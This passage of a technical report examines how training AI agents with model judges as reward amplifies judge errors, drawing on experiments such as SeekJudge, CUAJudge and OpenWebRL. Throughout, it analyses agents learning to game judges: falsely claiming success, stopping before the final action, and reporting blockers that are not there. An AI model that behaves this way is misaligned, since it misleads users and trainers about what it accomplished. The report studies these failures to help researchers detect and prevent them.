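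On this task, near misses would eventually disappear, because the judge accepts true completions twice as often as near misses. But after one round of training, the agent produces more near misses than it did at the start, and their share of its unsuccessful attempts has risen from 38 to 93 percent.

An impossible task has no true completions to displace the false ones. Suppose the agent falsely claims success in 30 percent of its attempts and honestly reports the problem in the other 70 percent, and the judge again accepts 45 percent of false claims and 2 percent of honest reports. False claims rise to 91 percent of attempts after one round and to more than 99 percent after two. If the judge's errors had been random, it would have accepted both kinds of failure equally often and the shares would not have changed.

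A trainer who relied on the judge's overall false positive rate would have overestimated the policy's success. On the feasible task, the judge initially accepts 18 percent of failures. After one round it accepts 42 percent, although its standards are the same, because most of the remaining failures are near misses. A trainer who used the initial rate and assumed random errors would predict that 86 percent of attempts succeed after two rounds, but in the example, only 73 percent do. Egashira and colleagues saw a larger shift in arithmetic training, where a checker that accepted nearly correct answers ended up accepting almost every wrong answer.

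### The same selection in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning follows a similar rule but moves in smaller steps. If each update raises the expected reward while keeping the agent close to its previous policy, the share of behaviour $i$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta p_i=\eta\,p_i\,(q_i-\bar q),\qquad \bar q=\sum_j p_j q_j ,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Biologists know this as the replicator equation, and use it to describe how types with above-average fitness spread through a population. Rad and colleagues use it to describe training as natural selection among a model's ways of answering.

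At the start of the feasible example, $q_i-\bar q$ is 0.575 for true completions, 0.125 for near misses and −0.305 for honest failures. True completions and near misses therefore become more common and honest failures less common, as in rejection fine-tuning. Near misses keep becoming more common until the average acceptance rate passes 45 percent. With small steps this could take many updates, but the trainer can also measure the agent more often.

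The rule holds even without an explicit penalty for rejected attempts. Under the WebGym objective, a rejected attempt adds nothing to the update, but its behaviour still loses share when others gain. Unlike the equation, ordinary gradient steps also push common behaviours harder than rare ones, so a rare behaviour with a slightly above-average acceptance rate can lose share at first.

### When a false positive grows

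Four conditions make it likely that training will amplify a wrongly accepted behaviour.

A wrong verdict can change the policy only if the agent can choose the behavior that causes it. For example, an agent can choose to stop at the cart, but it can't make a shop display a price that the judge will misread. If the judge misreads the price regardless of what the agent does, the agent has nothing to learn from the error.

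Second, the agent must already behave this way sometimes. If $p_i$ is zero, the formula keeps it at zero, and Rad and colleagues derive the same limit for GRPO. A very rare behaviour may also be missing from a batch by chance. If it occurs in 0.1 percent of attempts, it has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a batch of 1,000. The zero limit is less strict for a real neural network, because training on one behaviour can make related ones more likely.

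Third, the judge must accept it more often than the agent's alternatives. In the feasible example, the share of near misses would not have grown in the first round if the judge had accepted fewer than 27 percent of them. To keep the share of false claims from growing on the impossible task, the judge would have had to accept fewer than 2 percent of them, because the only alternative was an honest report, which it almost always rejected. The same judge can therefore be strict enough for one task and far too lenient for another. A trainer can also reduce the advantage of false claims by rewarding honest reports.

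Fourth, the behaviour must carry over to other tasks. Learning to accept a particular wrong date helps the agent only if that date comes up again, but stopping before the checkout can earn a reward on any shopping site with the same judge. Carry-over can also make a few examples matter. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible and the others resemble the feasible example, only about 5 percent of the accepted attempts come from impossible tasks. But nine in ten of those are false claims, and from them the agent learns to make such claims when it can't find what the user wants.

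A behaviour can meet all four conditions without preventing success. An agent that ends every attempt with a confident message may still complete its tasks, but one that always stops at the cart can't complete a purchase. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect judge would have assigned to all outputs containing a given pattern. In their arithmetic experiments, rewarding a common pattern tended to make performance collapse if the pattern's conditional advantage was negative and plateau if it was positive.

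### What the example leaves out

The filtering formula assumes that the agent imitates the accepted attempts perfectly. A real agent may move only part of the way towards them, especially if the trainer uses few updates or mixes in human demonstrations. If it moved halfway, the share of near misses after one round would be 36 percent instead of 42. Trainers also commonly penalise departures from the original model, which limits the change. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, training settles at a balance between the reward and the original policy instead of eliminating the less rewarded behaviour.

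The formula also assumes that acceptance rates stay fixed, which may make it too optimistic. Within each category, training favors the attempts that the judge accepts most easily. Suppose the judge accepts 80 percent of one kind of near miss and 10 percent of another, and the agent produces both equally often. The average is 45 percent, as in the example. After one round, eight in nine near misses are of the first kind, and the judge accepts 72 percent of all near misses. Near misses would then make up about 38 percent of attempts after the second round, instead of 27 percent.

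The agent also has more than three behaviours, and learning on one task affects others. A better agent may find new ways to complete a task, which would lower the share of near misses faster than the formula predicts. Batches are finite, so the accepted attempts may not match the expected proportions. The percentages illustrate how selection works and are not a forecast for any particular training run.

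### Correcting the reward for random errors

If the trainer knows the judge's error rates, it may seem possible to undo the errors mathematically. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing this. The backward correction replaces each verdict with

$$\hat R=\frac{R-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to a single attempt. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.2$, an accepted attempt earns 1.29 and a rejected one earns −0.14. On average, a real success earns exactly 1 and a failure earns 0. If the judge makes many errors, the denominator is small, so each verdict produces a large positive or negative reward and training becomes unstable.

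The forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false negative rate $\beta$. It multiplies the update for an accepted attempt by $\beta$ and the update for a rejected one by $\beta-1$. Successes then have an average weight of zero, and failures have an average weight of $-(1-\alpha-\beta)$. The agent learns by moving away from failures, and its average update has the same direction as one that moves towards successes.

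Both corrections assume that the error rates depend only on an attempt's true outcome, and not otherwise on what the model wrote. Under this assumption, the uncorrected update already has the right direction on average, so Egashira and colleagues describe this kind of correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. Any further benefit has to come from practical details of training, such as limited batches or caps on the size of an update. GRPO's reward normalisation would also cancel any corrections made before it, so Cai and colleagues skip that step and apply the corrections directly in the update.

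They tested the corrections on mathematical reasoning, where a program compares the model's final answer with a known one. The errors of such programs are mostly false negatives, such as rejecting a correct fraction written in an unexpected form. To estimate the false negative rate during training, the researchers had a small language model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. With this estimate, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the program alone, across four models. Using a language model directly as the judge gave lower average accuracy than using the program for all four models.

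Another test partly dropped the assumption of constant error rates. The false positive rate stayed at 20 percent, but the false negative rate was 5 percent for some answer formats and 45 percent for others. Training without a correction lowered average accuracy from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, while training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2 percent and with the forward correction to 31.9 percent. Both corrections evidently still worked when the false negative rate depended on format. Uncorrected training made the model worse even though $1-\alpha-\beta$ was at least 0.35 for every format, so a positive value does not guarantee improvement in practice. The test did not cover a false positive rate that depends on what the model does, which is the case that matters most for web agents.

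### Why corrections and votes miss systematic errors

A correction based on overall error rates treats all accepted attempts alike. In the feasible example, the judge's initial rates are $\alpha=0.18$ and $\beta=0.10$. Applying the backward correction with these rates gives the following average rewards.

| Behaviour | Average reward before | Average reward after | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
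| True completion | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Near miss | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Honest failure | 0.02 | −0.22 | 0 |

The correction brings the average reward for failures to zero, but near misses still earn a positive reward and honest failures a negative one. For the same reason, the false claim on the impossible task still earns more reward than the honest report. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a bias remains when the judge's errors are related to the model's behaviour, and recommend making the judge more reliable in such cases. Gupta and Joshi report that in another study, the forward correction failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. They found no test of either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

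A more detailed correction would need a separate acceptance rate for each behaviour, and the trainer would have to know which attempts were near misses. The trainer could then reject those attempts directly and would not need a correction.

Majority voting helps little when the judge accepts near misses almost half the time. If the judge had a 45 percent chance of accepting a near miss on each independent verdict, a majority vote of nine verdicts would accept 38 percent of near misses and nearly all true completions. The share of near misses after one round would be 36 percent instead of 42 percent. Voting would further raise the acceptance rate of any behaviour that the judge accepts more than half the time, as with agreement bias.

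Even the small improvement for near misses requires independent votes, and the repeated runs by Rosset and colleagues suggest that one judge's verdicts on the same attempt are not independent. Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the combined votes of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

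## Which judge errors become agent habits

Training can turn a judge's error into a habit if the agent can repeat the behaviour and the judge accepts it more often than the alternatives. Testing this requires a training run in which a model judge supplies the reward and a more reliable check scores the same attempts. In the clearest such run, judged success rose by 30 points while true success rose by 5. It is much less certain which behaviours account for such a gap.

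### What a training run has to measure

Training reward can rise because the agent completes more tasks or because the judge accepts more failures, and many published results do not separate the two. *ZeroGUI* (2025), which trained agents on model-written tasks with model-judged rewards, reports relative improvements of 63 percent for one agent and 14 percent for another. Bai and colleagues raised their agent's success rate from 26.2 to 42.9 percent on websites not used in training. These gains suggest that training with a model judge can work, but they don't show what the agent learned from the judge's mistakes.

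Other parts of the training method also affect the result. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, cutting the step limits by a third raised the best score from 38.2 to 42.9 percent. More than a quarter of the total gain therefore came with a change unrelated to the judge.

Comparisons with a programmatic reward are even rarer. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier work and found that researchers had mostly compared model judges with each other or with an untrained agent, or had added a judge's score to a programmatic reward. As far as they know, their study is the first to replace an environment's programmatic reward with a model judge and compare the resulting agents.

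### Judged and true success on the same attempts

Wan and colleagues used three groups of OSWorld desktop tasks, which involved the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. They trained a separate agent for each group with GRPO and changed only the reward. It came either from OSWorld's programmatic checks or from one of three judges:

- CUAJudge reads many screenshots together in one model call.
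- OS-Themis divides the judging among several model agents.
- SeekJudge, the researchers' own design, turns the attempt into a written timeline, then examines one screenshot at a time to answer specific questions.

Every training attempt received two verdicts, one from the reward being tested and one from the programmatic check. The table shows how the verdicts changed over 75 updates for agents based on Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the three groups of tasks. The last column is the success rate on separate test tasks, averaged over five evaluations during training.

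| Reward | Rise in judged success | Rise in checked success | Judged minus checked, start | Judged minus checked, end | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 | 25.6% |

At the start, CUAJudge was stricter overall than the programmatic check. By the end, the success rate it reported was 17.7 points too high, so at least 17.7 of every 100 attempts were failures that it accepted. The number was higher if it also rejected some successes.

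If the judge's error rates had stayed fixed, judged success would have risen by no more than true success, which rose 5.1 points. Judged success rose 30.1 points, so the error rates changed as the agent changed. Part of the shift could be harmless, since an agent that learns to leave clearer evidence on the screen will have fewer successes rejected. But judged success ended 17.7 points above true success, and only accepted failures can produce that excess.

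The programmatic checks also make mistakes. Wan and colleagues compared such checks with a strong model judge on about 1,000 attempts from another benchmark and found 71 disagreements. A person who didn't know which verdict came from the judge sided with it on 48. That would mean the checks were wrong on around 5 percent of attempts, too few to explain CUAJudge's excess unless training made such errors much more common.

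CUAJudge had looked like the safer choice on fixed collections of attempts. Its published results on AgentRewardBench, using GPT-5-mini, imply a false positive rate of about 7 percent, compared with about 10 percent for SeekJudge. On the researchers' own benchmark, CUAJudge also had higher precision with both models tested. But those attempts came from agents that had not trained against the judge, and a low false positive rate on them is evidently a poor predictor of what happens once an agent is rewarded for finding the judge's errors.

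One of CUAJudge's weaknesses may have contributed to the gap. Wan and colleagues tested the judge on 123 attempts whose outcome could be determined from a single screenshot, which they always included. When they added other screenshots from the same attempt, the judge's precision fell from 56 to 45 percent and its recall rose slightly. Adding meaningless images instead did not lower its overall score. An agent could exploit this weakness by taking extra steps that look relevant. The researchers report the size of the gap but not the behaviour that caused it, and they did not test whether their agent took such steps.

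### How much the exploited judge cost

On the test tasks, the Qwen agents trained with CUAJudge scored 5 points lower than those trained with the programmatic check. The standard error of such a difference, estimated from the variation between repeated runs, is about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. By contrast, agents built on a second model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, scored 24.5 percent with CUAJudge and 22.9 percent with the programmatic check.

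OS-Themis, by comparison, remained too strict throughout. The checks confirmed all but 2.9 points of its rise, yet the Qwen agents trained with it did no better on the test tasks than those trained with CUAJudge. Rejecting many successes apparently hurt the agents about as much here as accepting many failures.

SeekJudge, by contrast, was lenient throughout, and its agents matched or beat those trained with the programmatic check. They led by 5.1 points with UI-TARS and by 1.5 points with Qwen, though the Qwen difference is within the noise. The Qwen agents trained with the programmatic check had a higher success rate on their training tasks (56.2 against 48.9 percent), so they may have overfit the small set of tasks. Each group had only 12 to 24 training tasks.

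SeekJudge's result calls for caution for two reasons. First, before training, the researchers fitted its scoring formula to about 1,000 attempts labelled by the programmatic checks, so the judge partly relied on the reward it was meant to replace. On the Impress tasks with UI-TARS, a version without this fitting still reached 36.5 percent, compared with 30.4 percent for the programmatic reward and 38.8 percent for the fitted version. Second, results for a single group of tasks can vary widely. When the researchers applied SeekJudge's step scores to individual steps, success on the operating-system tasks fell by 10.0 points with UI-TARS and rose by 10.3 with Qwen.

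### Swapping the judge on live websites

*OpenWebRL* describes a similar experiment with web agents. The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking to imitate 412 accepted attempts by a larger model, then used GRPO on about 2,200 tasks on live websites. Their main judge, GPT-4.1, received the task, the agent's actions with feedback from the browser, three recent screenshots, and the final answer.

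They then replaced GPT-4.1 with two smaller judges: Qwen3-VL-8B without further training, and an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on 12,500 attempts labelled by GPT-4.1.

With the untrained judge, the agent earned higher training rewards but had a substantially lower success rate on Online-Mind2Web. Both measures stayed close to those from GPT-4.1 when the trained judge was used. The final agents averaged 68.3 percent with the trained judge and 68.4 percent with GPT-4.1 over three benchmarks. The two small judges were about the same size, so a small model can supply a usable reward if it has learned from suitable examples, which in this case came from agents' attempts during online training.

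The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, a 2024 system that trained its reward model on the agent's own attempts. As the agent changed, the reward model's training data therefore included the new kinds of failure. The survey still lists robustness under long training as an open problem.

The untrained judge's result is weaker evidence of a learned habit than CUAJudge's. GPT-4.1 also scored the evaluation curves, so any failure it tends to accept would have counted as a success. In addition, the training reward and the evaluation came from different tasks, so a gap between them can arise when an agent overfits to its training tasks, even with a good judge.

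In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers kept the judge fixed and varied the number of training passes over each batch of attempts. With three passes, the training reward stayed high while success on the evaluation tasks peaked early and then declined. Two passes gave the best result. Reusing old attempts too often can therefore produce the same warning sign as a judge that the agent has learned to exploit.

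The final benchmark scores come from other judges, which also make errors. For Online-Mind2Web, the researchers used AgentTrek's judging method with o4-mini. The same method with GPT-4o had agreed with people on only about two-thirds of attempts, so the reported success rate of 67.0 percent is an uncertain estimate of how often the agent succeeded.

The choice of update also mattered. Evaluation success exceeded 50 percent with GRPO but fell below 30 percent when the researchers replaced it with online filtered imitation, which learns only from accepted attempts. False positives could have contributed to the decline, but the imitation run also lacked a sampling method that stabilised training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's errors as the cause. Bai and colleagues improved their agent with almost the same kind of update, so filtered imitation doesn't always fail.

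### Changing the reward but keeping the judge

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tested the backward correction on desktop agents. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, received only the instruction and the last screenshot. They trained UI-TARS agents once with the raw verdicts and once with rewards corrected using error rates estimated on separate tasks.

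| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts, one agent for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected rewards, one agent for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw verdicts, one agent per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected rewards, one agent per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The judge's reported results on Linux imply that it accepted about 25 percent of failed attempts and rejected about 52 percent of successful ones, so the average reward for success was only about 0.23 higher than for failure. Even so, training a Linux agent on the raw verdicts raised its OSWorld score by 13.5 points. Sumyk and Kosovan write in their conclusion that raw rewards slightly harmed performance on OSWorld, which contradicts their own results.

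The correction added an average of 5.1 points for the separate agents and 1.6 points for the shared one. For random errors, it cannot change the average direction of the update. With the Linux error rates, it gives an accepted attempt a reward of about 3.3 and a rejected one about −1.1, which makes the gap between them more than four times as large as before. The benefit could come from this larger scale. Multiplying the raw rewards by the same factor would have tested that, but none of the five set-ups compared did this.

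The judge never saw the agent's text, so a confident summary could not have influenced it. An agent could still have learned to make the screen look as if the task were finished, but the experiment measured only success rates.

### Why lenient judges can still improve an agent

Two of these judges accepted many failures, but training with them still improved agents. Training with Sumyk and Kosovan's judge raised success rates on all three benchmarks compared with no training, and agents trained with SeekJudge did at least as well as those trained with programmatic checks. Both judges apparently favored successes over failures often enough for training to help.

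GRPO makes constant leniency less harmful because it subtracts the group's average reward. SeekJudge also gave graded scores, which let training distinguish a nearly complete failed attempt from a hopeless one.

The graded score was probably not the whole reason. On the Impress tasks with UI-TARS, SeekJudge's plain accept-or-reject verdict led to 35.9 percent test success, while the graded score alone led to 33.6 percent. Adding the average of the step scores raised the result to 38.8 percent.

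A failed attempt that the judge accepts can also contain useful work. An agent that opens the right shop, finds the product and sets the filters has practised most of a successful purchase, even if it stops at the cart. Rewarding that attempt may help a weak agent more than it hurts, because the agent is still learning those steps. Once it can do them reliably, the same reward mainly teaches it to stop before finishing. This may explain why lenient judges can help early in training and do harm later, but none of these experiments tracked individual behaviours closely enough to confirm it.

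### Claiming success and stopping early

When a judge relies too much on the agent's own account, the first habit to expect in the agent is claiming success without evidence. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges on four platforms, found that their most common error was accepting incomplete tasks. Their verdicts depended more on the agent's written history than on the screen.

The reward rules of a training run can add to the incentive to claim success falsely. In the OpenWebRL set-up, an attempt can earn a positive reward only if the agent declares the task done and gives an answer. Running out of steps and making a claim that the judge rejects both earn zero. An agent that has not finished by its last permitted step therefore loses no reward by claiming success, and it gains if the judge wrongly accepts the claim.

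The prediction that false claims will increase is therefore well supported. CUAJudge's widening gap is consistent with it, but nobody sorted the failures the judge accepted into false claims and other errors. Agents also make false claims before any training with a judge, so researchers would have to count them before and after training to attribute the habit to the reward.

The average length of an attempt at an Online-Mind2Web task fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9 during the main OpenWebRL run. This looks relevant to stopping early, because an agent that learned to omit the final action would take fewer steps.

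But there are several other ways to explain the decline:

- **The step limit.** Training attempts initially had at most 15 steps, and those that ran out earned nothing. This rewards finishing quickly even with a perfect judge.
- **Several actions per step.** The agent could click a search box, type and press Enter in one step, so fewer steps need not mean fewer actions.
- **Better navigation.** Evaluation success rose over the same period, and an agent that makes fewer wrong turns needs fewer steps.

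The demonstrations may also have encouraged short attempts. For each task, the researchers had a larger model make four attempts and kept the shortest one that GPT-4.1 accepted. If GPT-4.1 mistakenly accepted an attempt that stopped early, this rule would favour it over a longer, complete one. Andrade and colleagues found that judges miss short failures most often, which makes this risk greater. But imitation came before reinforcement learning, so it can explain a tendency already present when reinforcement learning began better than the later decline from 14.0 to 8.9.

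### Near misses and unsupported answers

A judge that overlooks one requirement rewards the agent for taking the first plausible item. Trained agents do miss requirements. OpenWebRL attributes 27 of 100 failed attempts from several stages of training to problems with reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of requirements. In long shopping tasks, for example, the agent might satisfy most conditions on price, colour, rating and size but miss one.

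In one attempt, the user asked for the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. The agent searched near Quincy, Washington, set the rating filter and reported a dentist 0.2 miles away. In its reasoning, the agent placed Quincy in the "zip code 98011 area", although the dentist's address had a different code. The trained judge rejected the attempt because the search location was wrong. A judge that checked only the filter and the distance would have rewarded it.

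Bai and colleagues describe a similar failure. The user asked which food groups the Whole30 diet excludes and why each is excluded. The agent listed the groups but gave only general reasons. The judge accepted the answer when given only the task description, but rejected it when given a list of criteria written for the task. A human evaluator also rejected it.

Neither example shows that training strengthened a habit. The 100 failures have no matching sample from the untrained model, which may have missed requirements even more often. The OpenWebRL paper also describes two long shopping tasks in which the trained agent rejected products that met only some of the conditions. These examples were also hand-picked, but they are a reminder that training with an imperfect judge can improve attention to detail.

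Answering from memory is harder to study because the answer may be right. OpenWebRL's judge could accept some answers that no page supports, because its instructions allowed it to consider information missing from the screenshots if it was consistent with the screenshots and the list of actions. This rule may be necessary when the judge sees only three screenshots, since the agent could have read the fact on an earlier page. But it leaves the judge with no direct way to distinguish a fact the agent read earlier from one it remembered.

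Agents can also learn shortcuts from demonstrations. Awadallah and colleagues prohibited their demonstration agent from writing complex web addresses that bypassed a site's search forms. They wanted the smaller agent trained on those demonstrations to learn to use the page, and it would also have had difficulty reproducing the addresses. If an agent trained on less carefully chosen demonstrations bypasses search forms, it may have learned to do so from the demonstrations rather than from the judge.

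### Blocker reports and longer explanations

In OpenWebRL, a phrase search of the agent's reasoning found that the share of steps mentioning blockers, such as CAPTCHAs or denied access, rose from 14.2 to 23.7 percent. This could mean that the agent learned to blame the website.

Summaries of earlier actions rose from 14.5 to 21.4 percent of steps, but attempts also became shorter. If the figures cover the same attempts, the agent summarized earlier actions in about 2.0 steps per attempt at the start and 1.9 at the end. The number of steps per attempt that mentioned a blocker also barely changed, from about 2.0 to 2.1.

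An agent may also mention a blocker, such as a CAPTCHA, and then try another route instead of giving up. Real obstacles accounted for 51 of the 100 failures in the manual review, which covered attempts made without the service that helps browsers avoid blocking. The reward gave agents little reason to report a task as impossible unless the judge counted the report as success. The claim that training will make false reports more common is therefore only a prediction, and it applies mainly to trainers who reward such reports.

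The agent's explanations did become longer. Steps that summarised earlier actions grew from an average of 332 to 542 tokens, and those that discussed a blocker from 273 to 440. Steps with none of the patterns grew only from 282 to 325. The agent also more often wrote out how its result met each of the user's conditions.

OpenWebRL's judge received the agent's actions and final answer, but not the reasoning in which the researchers found these patterns. The longer reasoning could therefore have affected the verdict only indirectly, by changing what the agent did or how it wrote the answer. A judge that read the reasoning and was influenced by detailed, confident text would reward these patterns.

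It also had a practical use, because the agent kept only the latest screenshot and its notes were its main record of earlier pages. In a version trained without access to its previous reasoning, success fell by 23.7 points on Online-Mind2Web and by 8.6 and 14.6 points on the other two benchmarks. Better note-taking explains the growth at least as well as an attempt to persuade the judge. To measure persuasion, researchers would need to compare agents trained with different judges on the length and confidence of their final answers, which the judge did read.

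### Ranking the evidence

This section ranks judge errors by how directly these training runs connect each one to a change in the agent. A low rank means the link is poorly tested, not that the error is harmless.

| Rank | Judge error | Habit it would reward | Evidence from training | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts more failures as the agent adapts | Any behaviour that this judge wrongly accepts | Measured with CUAJudge, but the behaviour is unidentified | Errors in the programmatic checks; fewer successes wrongly rejected |
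| 2 | Overlooks a missing last action | Stopping early | Attempts became shorter; omitted final actions were not counted | Step limits and more efficient work |
| 3 | Believes an unsupported claim | Declaring success without evidence | Predicted from a common judge error and the reward rules | False claims already present in the original model |
| 4 | Misses one requirement | Taking the first plausible item | Individual cases in trained agents; growth not measured | Difficulty keeping track of many conditions |
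| 5 | Gives credit for detailed, confident text | Longer summaries | Reasoning grew, but the judge did not read it | Notes that help the agent remember earlier pages |
| 6 | Accepts a false report of a blocker | Reporting tasks as impossible | Blocker remarks per attempt stayed about the same | Real access problems on live websites |
| 7 | Accepts an answer that no page supports | Answering from memory | Predicted only | Shortcuts learned from demonstrations |

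## Judges that check the website themselves

A judge that only reads the agent's record can't check an order page that the agent never opened. One remedy is to let the judge operate the browser or call software tools after the agent stops, so that it can collect its own evidence before giving a verdict. This helps more when the record lacks the deciding fact than when the judge has the fact and misinterprets it. Judges of this kind still accept many failed attempts.

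### From reading a record to gathering evidence

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes such a judge as a loop. In simplified notation, each pass through the loop is

$$c_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid k_t),\qquad k_{t+1}=u\big(k_t,\,c_t,\,\Omega(c_t)\big)$$

Here $k_t$ is the information the judge has before check $t$, and $\pi$ is how it chooses that check, $c_t$. The website or tool, $\Omega$, returns the result $\Omega(c_t)$, and $u$ adds it to the judge's information. After the last check, the judge bases its verdict on all the information it has. Taking a vote among several verdicts from the same judge doesn't meet the survey's definition, because at least one check has to do more than repeat the overall score.

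For a web task, the judge first turns the instruction into claims that a page could confirm or refute. It then opens the relevant pages, checks each claim against them, and accepts the attempt only if every claim holds.

Judges that check an agent's work themselves were first tested on coding agents. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), a judge with tools matched the human consensus on 90 to 92 percent of requirements for the OpenHands agent, while a plain model judge matched it on 60 to 71 percent. The test set had 55 software development tasks, according to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025). Code is easier to inspect than a shopping account because the files stay where the agent left them.

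### Checking an order

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to order two boxes of a certain cereal for delivery to their home address. The agent clicks "Place order" and stops while the next page is still loading, so its record doesn't show whether the order went through. The judge opens the order history in the same account and finds the following.

| Claim | Where the judge looks | What it finds | Result |
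|---|---|---|---|
| The agent placed an order during this attempt | Order history | One order at 14:07; the attempt began at 14:02 | Met |
| The order contains the right cereal | Order details | The right brand and size | Met |
| The quantity is two | Order details | One box | Not met |
| The delivery address is the user's home | Order details | The home address | Met |

The attempt fails because of the quantity. In the Cocoa Puffs attempt, where the agent stopped at the cart, the judge would have found no order.

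The time of the order matters because in GRPO the agent attempts the same task several times. If all the attempts use one account, an order placed in the first would make the later ones look successful too. The trainer needs a fresh account for each attempt, or a list of the orders that existed before that attempt began.

An empty order history is weaker evidence of failure than an order with the wrong quantity, because the shop may take a minute to list a new order or the judge may have opened the wrong account. A judge that can't load the page has no evidence about the order, so it should report that it is uncertain instead of rejecting the attempt.

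### Deciding what to check, and when

In *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a short checking task, and an agent that specialises in operating phones carries it out. If the user asked for a photo, for example, the phone agent looks for the newest picture in the gallery. It then writes a list of claims summarising what it and the agent being judged saw, and the general model compares the claims.

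Finding a page is usually easier than completing the original task. On three phone benchmarks, the same agent completed 64 to 67 percent of the checking tasks, in about six steps each, but only 28 to 54 percent of the original tasks, which took 12 to 15 steps. A judge can therefore check some work that it couldn't have done, although the agent failed to complete about a third of the checks.

Dai and colleagues report that their system averaged 93.7 percent accuracy on phone tasks, compared with 88.4 percent for the best judge that only read the record. When they added the system's components one at a time, the published figures imply that the false positive rate fell from about 16 percent with none to about 5.5 percent with all of them. There is less evidence from browsers. On 46 tasks in Chrome, the system's accuracy was 93.5 percent, compared with 87.0 percent for the best alternatives,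 a difference of three verdicts.

In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), the judge starts with the agent's screenshots, since it doesn't need to check further if they already show whether the agent succeeded. In one task, an agent had to switch on "Do Not Disturb" on a desktop computer, and the screenshots didn't show whether it had. The judge opened the system menu, ran several commands to read the settings, and concluded that the agent had failed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that this method raised accuracy on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, from 84.7 to 92.9 percent.

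A weaker model may use its access to the website or computer badly. *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification* tested several judging methods with the same 4-billion-parameter model. On OSWorld attempts, the method from *Agentic Reward Modeling* agreed with programmatic checks 65 percent of the time, while a judge that read only screenshots agreed 72 percent of the time.

Their own judge learned from experience what to check and when to stop. It marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or unresolved, and sends only the unresolved ones to a second model that operates the computer. One violated requirement is enough to reject the attempt, so if every slide in a presentation needs notes, for example, the judge can stop at the first slide without them.

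After training, the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the programmatic checks on 82.0 percent of OSWorld attempts, compared with 74.1 percent when it couldn't inspect the computer. On attempts from WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of WebArena, it reached only 62.8 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for the best judges that used the same underlying model but read only the record. The 4-billion-parameter judge had trained only on desktop tasks, so training on websites might improve its result.

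### What AJ-Bench measured

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same models as judges with and without access to the environment. It has 155 tasks, 516 attempts and 60 tools in three domains: web search, data systems (files and databases), and office software. For search tasks, the judge browses live web pages. For the other two domains, the researchers replay the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, then let the judge inspect it.

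In one example, an agent gave 9 August 2025 as the release date of a technical report's latest version. A judge without tools couldn't verify this. A judge with a browser opened the report's page, found that the date was 19 September, and rejected the answer.

Shi, Wang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score instead of accuracy. Access to the environment raised the overall F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored 75.1 from reading the record alone, which was higher than GPT-5 mini's score with access.

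F1 can rise even when a judge accepts more failures, if the judge also accepts enough additional real successes. The false positive rates are less encouraging than the F1 scores. Each entry in the last three columns shows the value without access, then with it.

| Task type | Tasks | Attempts | F1, DeepSeek-V3.2 | False positive rate, DeepSeek-V3.2 | False positive rate, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
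| Broad web search | 9 | 27 | 64 → 72 | 44% → 41% | 40% → 18% |
| Deep web search | 52 | 156 | 63 → 82 | 21% → 36% | 39% → 37% |
| Files | 24 | 129 | 60 → 73 | 50% → 49% | 42% → 38% |
| Databases | 18 | 100 | 66 → 73 | 70% → 57% | 46% → 35% |
| Presentations | 21 | 42 | 58 → 83 | 11% → 11% | 14% → 16% |
| Text documents | 12 | 24 | 70 → 79 | 39% → 28% | 39% → 28% |
| Spreadsheets | 19 | 38 | 70 → 80 | 33% → 19% | 37% → 9% |

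On deep web search, DeepSeek-V3.2's false positive rate rose by 15 points, but its false negative rate fell from 49 to 17 percent, so it still had its second-largest gain in F1. On file tasks, it still accepted about half of the failures even though it could open every file. Some groups are small, but these results don't support the assumption that access alone makes a judge strict.

Shi, Wang and colleagues left shopping and travel tasks out of the benchmark because prices and pages change too quickly for a repeatable test, so the results don't show how well a judge would read an order history.

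### What checking fixes and what it leaves

Checking the website addresses two of the errors that affect judges of recorded attempts. A judge that opens the filter menu doesn't have to rely on the agent's statement that it applied a filter. It can also scroll to a part of the page that the agent's screenshots cut off.

A judge that opens a new page to check the result can misread that page too. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, at least 78 percent of errors in every AJ-Bench category came from misinterpreting what a tool returned or reasoning wrongly from correct evidence. Failing to call a tool accounted for at most 22 percent.

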